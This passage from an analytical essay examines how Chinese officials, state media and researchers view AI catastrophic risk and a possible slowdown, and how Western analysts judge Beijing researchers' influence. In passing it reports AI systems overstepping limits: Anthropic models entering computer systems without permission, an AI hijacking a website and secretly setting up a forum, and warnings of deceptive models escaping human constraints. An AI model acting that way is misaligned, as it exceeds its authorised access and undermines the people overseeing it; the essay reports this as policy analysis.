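Chen acknowledged the danger, listing the four incidents in which Anthropic's models had entered real computer systems without permission and citing OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Chen also criticised Trump for saying that whoever wins AI "wins", and argued that declaring a winner would not remove shared risks. The newspaper objected both to Amodei's plan for slowing down and to American politicians who put the race ahead of safety. But none of the experts Chen quoted suggested that China should slow down, and one of them, the industry analyst Ma Jihua, said that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

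Xiao Qian, a scholar at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, also contributed to the rebuttal, pointing out to the *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This is a fair comment on Amodei's interests, but it does not address whether he was right about the risk, and someone could make it and still agree with Zeng. Xiao's contribution does show that state media can draw on the same institutions to answer foreign warnings and to issue Chinese ones.

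Amodei had received a much warmer welcome in China earlier in the year. AI Frontiers found that AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called him "gentle and elegant" when summarising an essay he published in January. The essay also attacked the Communist Party, but Chinese editors tended to leave this out. Only 18 per cent of the Chinese sources on the essay mentioned competition between China and the United States, and the financial news provider Wall Street News translated nearly all of it but cut the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. Individual editors probably made these choices without state instructions. Their omissions allowed the warning about AI to circulate without the hostility towards China, whereas in September the ministries responded to the hostility.

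Chinese media were still reporting American warnings seriously that month. Four days before Guo spoke, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) gave a long account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Shanghai site told readers that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align such advanced systems, and that people might be losing their understanding and control of AI. In the site's account, Pachocki did not call on China to do anything.

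Some Chinese executives reach the opposite conclusion to Zeng's. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried American companies. According to Thorbecke, he said that Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. On this view, the researchers may be right about superintelligence, but China is not the country that should slow down.

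### What the minister of state security fears

Chen Yixin's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace* the day after Amodei published his. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, saw no sign that the timing was coordinated. Its other report on the essay, which drew on Bloomberg, noted that the minister did not mention the American calls for a slowdown.

JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, summarises the six dangers Chen described, the first of which was political security. He wrote that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, and that more than 500 million people in China already used AI products. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that the dangers he listed included threats to China's institutions and ideology.

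The second danger he listed was cyberattack. He said two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked the start of a stage in which AI would find security flaws on an industrial scale and attack automatically. The other dangers he listed were espionage and leaks, foreign control of chips and standards, disruption to how China governs society, and AI in warfare.

None of the six is an AI system that escapes human control. Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the minister did not mention human extinction either. In most of the minister's examples, a person or a foreign state uses AI against China. He also wanted China to seize AI's opportunities. An American model that can break into Chinese power stations is, if anything, a reason for China to build its own strong model sooner.

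The risks Chen listed were mostly the traditional concerns of a security service. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) could easily give an English reader a different impression, because Zeng or Yao might well support a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

The ministry does pay some attention to AI systems that misbehave without a human enemy directing them. On 17 September it published details of AI that had "hijacked" a website and secretly set up an "underground forum", according to China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). A security service that publicises such cases will probably become interested in loss of control, but it may learn about the subject from accidents and its own technical staff rather than from the Beijing researchers.

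### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* had published on loss of control months before its best-known article on the subject. On 24 July its website carried a commentary by Zhong Yan on the break-in at Hugging Face. Zhong began by saying that what people had long worried about had finally happened. The commentary explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses up the Earth to do so. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people will completely lose control of AI, and gave the contrary view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

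Zhong concluded that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, but that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong said governments should speed up work on governance while the technology advanced, and leading companies should proceed prudently and add safeguards. Zhong partly blamed the United States for the accident, saying it had let the market guide AI and paid too little attention to safety.

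The November essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (2026), was more authoritative because it appeared in the journal itself. The byline includes no post or institution, and the name may be a pen name.

Most of the essay concerns relations between countries. Qing Yuan began with the difficulty of governing a technology that keeps improving itself, then turned to risks that cross borders, including forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and electricity systems, and weapons that could escalate a conflict through an error of judgement. The passage on survival is one sentence at the end of that list. In it, Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and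 that this could even threaten human survival.

Qing Yuan gave no evidence or source for this sentence, although the next paragraph, on the gap between rich and poor countries, cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and receive 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely than its English translation suggests, as an "intelligence burst". That could mean a sudden spurt of progress without the runaway self-improvement that Gao Wen and his co-authors described. But Qing Yuan's sentence also mentions unexpected goals and human survival, which makes the stronger meaning more likely.

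The proposed remedies are much less dramatic:

- Countries should speed up research on trustworthy AI and on tools for finding risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, and share the results openly.
- They should agree on safety red lines and build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but leave industry reasonable room to experiment.
- Richer countries should help poorer ones with computing power and training.
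- Governments should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

Qing Yuan did not ask anyone to slow down and did not define the red lines. The advice to start with less sensitive subjects is sensible diplomacy, but following it would postpone the talks that a threat to human survival seems to require. The idea of using AI to test and monitor AI would also mean more AI development.

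The essay relies throughout on Xi's speech in Shanghai that July and mentions none of the Beijing researchers. This proves little by itself, since a Party theorist has every reason to cite Xi instead of a professor. Zhong's commentary is stronger evidence, because the several people it quoted on loss of control were all foreigners. Zeng, Yao and Gao had all written or spoken on the subject, so Zhong could easily have quoted a Chinese authority. The omission suggests that Zhong was thinking more about the accident and the foreign debate than about the Beijing researchers' work, though Zhong may have read them and still chosen Hinton and Elon Musk because the public knew them better.

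### A policy signal or the journal's own opinion

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to have appeared in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. An expert had already raised threats to human survival on the CAC's website the year before. But the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials how to think about policy, and the journal's editors would have taken a considerable risk by printing the sentence against the leadership's wishes.

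On 27 November the journal's website published a shorter article on the challenges of AI governance that repeated the passage on survival word for word. A companion article repeated the remedies. By then Xi had met Trump and the sentence had attracted attention abroad, so it would have been a convenient time to drop it.

jacquesthibs acknowledges that other readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan went further than Xi, who had spoken in Shanghai about preventing loss of control but did not mention human survival. But the essay's remedies closely follow Xi's speech, including his complaint about countries that overstretch national security. If the leadership had decided that AI threatened human survival, the warning would probably have come with at least one new instruction.

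There is also slight evidence that two editors' interest in the subject may account for much of the coverage. Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming are credited with editing Zhong's commentary in July and planning both of the website's articles in November. They would still need their superiors' consent.

Chinese companies have given no public sign of treating Qing Yuan's essay as an instruction. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, "a very plain idea". The companies may not have had time to react, but the essay also did not mention them or ask them to stop.

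The most likely explanation, which falls between the two readings, is that party officials are now allowed to say in the most authoritative outlets that AI could threaten human survival, but have not been told to act differently because of it. An official who wants to fund research on loss of control can now cite *Qiushi*, which will carry more weight in a budget meeting than an interview with Zeng.

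### Half of the diagnosis

The texts suggest that the party-state has accepted only part of the researchers' diagnosis. Zeng argues that a superintelligent system might develop dangerous goals and that nobody knows how to prevent this. *Qiushi* has repeated the first claim. Qing Yuan's remedies make sense only if the second is wrong, or at least if better tools will solve the problem in time. An official who believes that would see no reason to slow down, because research on control can speed up along with research on everything else.

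Some of Zeng's other remedies have received more official support. International coordination appears in nearly every official text, and Qing Yuan also wanted red lines and emergency planning. These measures place little burden on Chinese developers, at least until someone defines the red lines, and Xi had already endorsed most of them. Slowing down would have an obvious drawback while Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones.

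No official is known to have publicly rejected Zeng's version of a slowdown, which did not involve keeping China behind. In September the ministries were answering Amodei, and Zhong argued against refusing to develop AI at all, which Zeng had not suggested. Officials may consider Zeng's idea unrealistic, or they may be staying silent to protect their bargaining position, since a government that offers to slow down before its rival does has less to offer in negotiations.

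The researchers are not united behind a slowdown either. Huang Tiejun prefers strengthening safeguards to making AI less capable, which is close to what Qing Yuan recommended. By November, Zeng himself was saying that developers did not have to sacrifice capability for safety. If that is true of the models they are building now, the officials who heard him had one less reason to ask anyone to slow down.

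## How outside analysts judge the researchers' influence

Foreign analysts have read many of the same speeches, standards and articles, but they disagree about how much the Beijing researchers influenced those texts. Few have studied the question first-hand. Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest have done most of the detailed work, and the Carnegie Endowment published their main studies.

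### The Carnegie studies

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues called the creation of CnAISDA "a significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophic risk. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They saw the researchers as a minority whose ideas were gaining influence, but found that the group had yet to turn its foreign contacts into safety policy at home, particularly rigorous testing of the most advanced Chinese models. They thought the motivation to deal with catastrophic risk might be limited in China, as it is elsewhere.

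It is debatable how much influence this victory shows, since the government probably wanted a voice in international discussions anyway. The researchers may still have decided what kind of body China got, including its attention to catastrophic risk.

The three returned to the subject later in 2025 in the AI Frontiers essay *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and sounded less enthusiastic. They praised the Shanghai AI Laboratory for tests much closer to British and American ones, some of which used the British institute's software. But they warned readers not to mistake relative progress for a high absolute level of concern or action. They wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. The essay is largely based on their June paper, so it updates their earlier assessment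 and is not an independent one.

Singer also helped develop the main rival explanation, the policy cycle described with Sheehan a month after the June paper. The two accounts are compatible if confidence and growth determine when leaders are willing to regulate, and the researchers affect which proposals are ready then. But the more the cycle explains, the less the researchers' persuasion can have mattered.

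### How Sheehan's view changed

In September 2024 Sheehan told Colville that two years earlier he would have said people in China sometimes discussed AI safety in private. He now saw some of the strongest signs yet that top leaders were listening to concerns about it. In an August 2024 article, Sheehan wrote that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still entangled with geopolitical competition and technological progress.

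When Colville asked him how well those leaders understood AI, he answered, "we don't really know". He said he would not be at all surprised if Andrew Yao addressed the Politburo, but Zheng Nanning gave the lecture at its next session on AI, seven months later. He also thought the text of a national AI law was at least two years away, and more than two years later no official draft is public.

In an April 2026 interview for the podcast Differentiated Understanding (*Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*), Sheehan called it "very naive" to assume that every official mention of *anquan* refers to AI safety in the Western sense. He had seen much more talk and awareness of catastrophic risk, but no binding safeguards against it. He was fairly confident that Chinese companies tested their models far less intensively than OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought this somewhat normal, because companies and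 governments that are behind worry less about dangers others will reach first. The biggest recent change he had noticed in how China saw AI's risks concerned jobs, which are not the Beijing researchers' main subject.

In November 2026, Sheehan remarked on the strength of *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival. The same month, in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), he and Sophie Zhuang judged that Chinese technology and policy circles had met calls for a slowdown with scepticism "rather than rejection", much as Americans had. This similarity is fairly weak evidence of Chinese support for a slowdown, since President Trump had also dismissed those calls.

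Over these two years Sheehan became surer that Chinese policymakers know about catastrophic risk, but he saw little new evidence that they had acted on it. He also seems to have relied less on individual scientists to explain policy. In 2024 he was looking for signs that Yao's message was reaching the leadership. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), published in July 2026, he expected each government to base its decisions on AI safety on national and political self-interest.

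### The dispute over convergence

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks many Western readers have misunderstood what China means by safety. In the summer of 2025, he wrote of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and foreign views. He named Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among those encouraging the idea. Clark had written that China cared about the same safety risks as Americans.

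Colville supported talks on catastrophic risk, but he worried that the Party's political aims constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that some of what the state calls safety is dangerous by the standards of freer societies. He cited a definition of catastrophic risk that includes authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. Under that definition, China could cooperate fully against AI-designed weapons while increasing another catastrophic risk.

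His evidence was the national content standard, a set of sample test questions, and the answers of three Chinese chatbots. These show what companies must do and how their products behave. Zhipu, for instance, regularly sends people to international safety meetings, but its chatbot denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process". Three chatbots and a few questions are enough to show that political control is real, but they cannot show whether the same companies or officials also worry about other dangers. A developer can censor a model and separately test whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

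The best reply to Colville is that official texts list weapons and loss of control separately from forbidden content. TC260 did this in its first risk framework, in 2024, which Colville did not discuss, and in more detail in its second, which came out a few weeks after his article. The drafters evidently distinguish these risks from forbidden content, but only the content standard supports a compulsory filing process. Colville is therefore right about what companies have to do, and Sheehan is right that officials have begun to use the word *anquan* for more than content. By April 2026 Sheehan was making both points.

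Channing Lee made the objection harder to answer in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation concerned with technological competition with China. Lee argued that Americans are debating safety against speed, while in China the main tension is between control and speed. Lee placed the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed, but admitted that the division is less clear in practice.

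Lee accepted that some people in China also worry about the most advanced models, including some at the science ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but thought they had "far less institutional authority" than either camp. Lee also asked whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. This view is close to the reading that the researchers are a niche group, and it could hold even if they are sincere and their vocabulary has spread.

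### The missing doomers

The sceptics' position was easier to defend in 2023. They could say that China hardly had an AI safety community, that Concordia AI was still trying to build one, and that almost nobody was doing technical alignment work. Some also dismissed Beijing's statements on AI governance as public relations, and pointed out that a government can regulate AI to keep order at home without wanting to limit how powerful AI becomes.

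The first part of that case soon became outdated. Singer and colleagues describe a noticeable rise in Chinese safety research by 2023, including long surveys of alignment methods. Chinese scientists also built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The argument about regulation is less outdated, because China's later rules still mostly concern how companies use AI and what it produces.

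In March 2026 the correspondent Vivian Wang raised the question again in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* She cited a KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which 69 per cent of people in China and 35 per cent of Americans said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Wang suggested that people in China are more optimistic because they use AI in many everyday services, officials promote it, and many associate new technology with the country's rapid rise out of poverty. Some parents told reporters they were comfortable with AI toys because they trusted the government not to permit anything harmful.

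Wang mentioned none of the Beijing researchers, although Zeng Yi had argued for slowing down only a month earlier. Her article is more useful as evidence about the public. People are so optimistic about AI that scientists who warn about superintelligence cannot count on the kind of anger that helped delivery riders.

The state may also have created some of this optimism. Wang reported that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and thought officials might be silencing pessimists. The same system publishes Zeng's warnings, possibly because a warning about superintelligence does not blame anyone in China for something that has already happened, while a self-driving car crash embarrasses a particular Chinese company.

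News reports published close together can give different impressions. On 14 September 2026 The Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. Two weeks later it carried a *New York Times* article by Lily Kuo under the title *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which imagined officials in Beijing responding to a rogue AI more simply, by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and rounding up the people responsible. Some officials may well think like that, but TC260's third framework had already allowed for the possibility that pulling the plug might fail.

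### What hopeful quotations leave out

The most optimistic collection of evidence is a three-page memo that MIRI published in July 2026. Seven of its twelve entries cover statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats or governments, and five cover scholars or CnAISDA. The memo presents them together as signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. The quotations are useful, but they are weak evidence of the researchers' influence because grouping them this way could lead a reader to think that Zeng and Xi speak for the same institution.

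Almost all the statements were also made to foreigners or international audiences, at places such as the United Nations, Davos and Bletchley Park. One would expect this if the researchers and officials were mainly representing China abroad. The memo doesn't cover budgets, compulsory tests or the content standard, which would help show whether anyone acted within China.

The memo cites the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian, who argued in April 2025 for rebuilding trust with the United States to deal with the "existential risks of AI". In September 2026 Xiao helped the *Global Times* rebut the American call for a slowdown, though MIRI could not have known about that in July. An equally selective list of quotations, beginning with Xiao's later comment and Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers might need to speed up, could have made China appear to reject cooperation.

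The memo also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025 instead of February. This makes Yao's June warning about deceptive models seem to closely follow the founding, though it came four months later. The error may come from the publication date of the paper by Singer and colleagues, which the memo cites and which came out in June.

### Interviews, interests and closed meetings

The Beijing researchers have a reason to overstate their influence to visitors, because a professor who seems to have the leadership's attention gets more invitations and better access to foreign officials. They may also understate it, since a scholar who boasted of changing the Party's mind could get into trouble at home. CnAISDA's leaders had an interest in telling outsiders that the government supported them, though an official later confirmed the claim.

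Interviews can also correct a mistaken reading of documents. When the CAC softened its generative AI rules in 2023, Sheehan expected it to interfere less with companies. He told Colville that entrepreneurs he met in Shanghai in July 2024 said the regulator was still constantly testing their models and changing its mind about which answers were allowed. These entrepreneurs had a motive to complain about regulation, but they also knew things that were not in the published rules.

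Sheehan judges whether Chinese participants in a dialogue are serious partly by how much they can say. If they offer only slogans about protecting humanity, he concludes that they have not thought about the problem. If they can explain how they would test for a danger and what a regulator would do with the result, he takes that as a sign of real work. This is a sensible way to judge individual participants but a poor way to judge the party-state, because institutions send their best-informed people to such meetings. Yao would pass easily even if no ministry had ever taken his advice. Sheehan allows for this, saying that such conversations do not guarantee action and that analysts must combine them with a clear view of China's interests.

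Analysts also have interests that could affect their judgments. Sheehan runs exchanges between American and Chinese experts and publicly argues for more of them, a position that is easier to defend if the Chinese experts have influence. MIRI wants governments to restrain AI together, and its case depends on China looking like a possible partner. SCSP's work on rivalry gives it a reason to stress the Party's pursuit of power, and the China Media Project studies how the Party controls information. These interests don't make their findings wrong, and Sheehan has often written against his apparent interest. For example, he considers binding agreements unlikely and thinks American officials should walk away if China offers to cooperate on safety only in exchange for chips.

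American arguments about AI policy make the problem worse. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, China never will, and so nobody can. Thompson, who is not a China specialist, spent two weeks consulting a dozen experts to check it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, is openly intended to refute the same argument. A traveller with that aim may ask good questions but will probably remember the encouraging answers best.

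Several of these accounts share the same few sources. Elmgren and Guest wrote the 2024 IAPS survey of Chinese counterparts to safety institutes before working on the Carnegie paper, which MIRI relies on. Sheehan is the main source for much of the journalism. The China Media Project noticed that two scientists who contributed to the content standard had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Such contacts may give the Carnegie analysts better information, but ten articles that agree may rest on the judgement of only a few people.

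Outside analysts can't observe closed meetings, which limits all their assessments of the researchers' influence. In an interview with Tristan Harris for the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, Sheehan stressed how much outsiders "don't know and can't know" about what happens inside China. Private advice may leave no public trace, whether or not it changed a leader's mind.

### Disagreements about facts and about influence

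The analysts have mostly measured different things.

| Source | Main evidence | What it is best at showing |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Interviews and Chinese-language documents | How the researchers built an institution |
| Differentiated Understanding (Sheehan) | Close reading of policy texts, and talks with Chinese experts | What policymakers know and write about |
| China Media Project | A standard, sample questions and three chatbots | What companies must do now |
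| SCSP | Official texts and the powers of each agency | Who has authority |
| MIRI | Quotations | Who says they want to cooperate |
| The New York Times | A survey, interviews and official messages | How the public feels about AI |

Outside analysts hardly disagree about binding rules, and none has identified one that requires Chinese developers to test for loss of control. They disagree about whether anything less counts as influence. Singer and colleagues count the creation of CnAISDA, because the researchers wanted a national institute and got one. Someone interested only in what happens to Chinese models could accept their whole account and still say that the researchers have had no influence so far. Judgments also depend on the comparison, since Chinese policy on catastrophic risk looks active compared with 2021 but limited compared with what Zeng is asking for.

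Other disagreements are about facts rather than definitions. Outsiders do not know how much dangerous-capability testing Chinese companies do in private, or whether Yao's and Xue Lan's advice reaches the top leaders. They are also unsure how many people in Chinese companies accept the premise of the warnings. jacquesthibs has the impression that people there are starting to believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, many of the engineers the researchers need to persuade do not yet accept that premise.

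The analysts also differ on what will happen next. Sheehan sees the gap between talk and rules as a stage in a long process, so he would expect more serious safeguards as Chinese companies reach the frontier. SCSP attributes the gap to the balance of power between agencies, which technical progress may not change. On that view, the security and industrial ministries could take over the issue of loss of control and treat it as a matter of cyber defence and product standards, without giving the scientists who raised it any more say.
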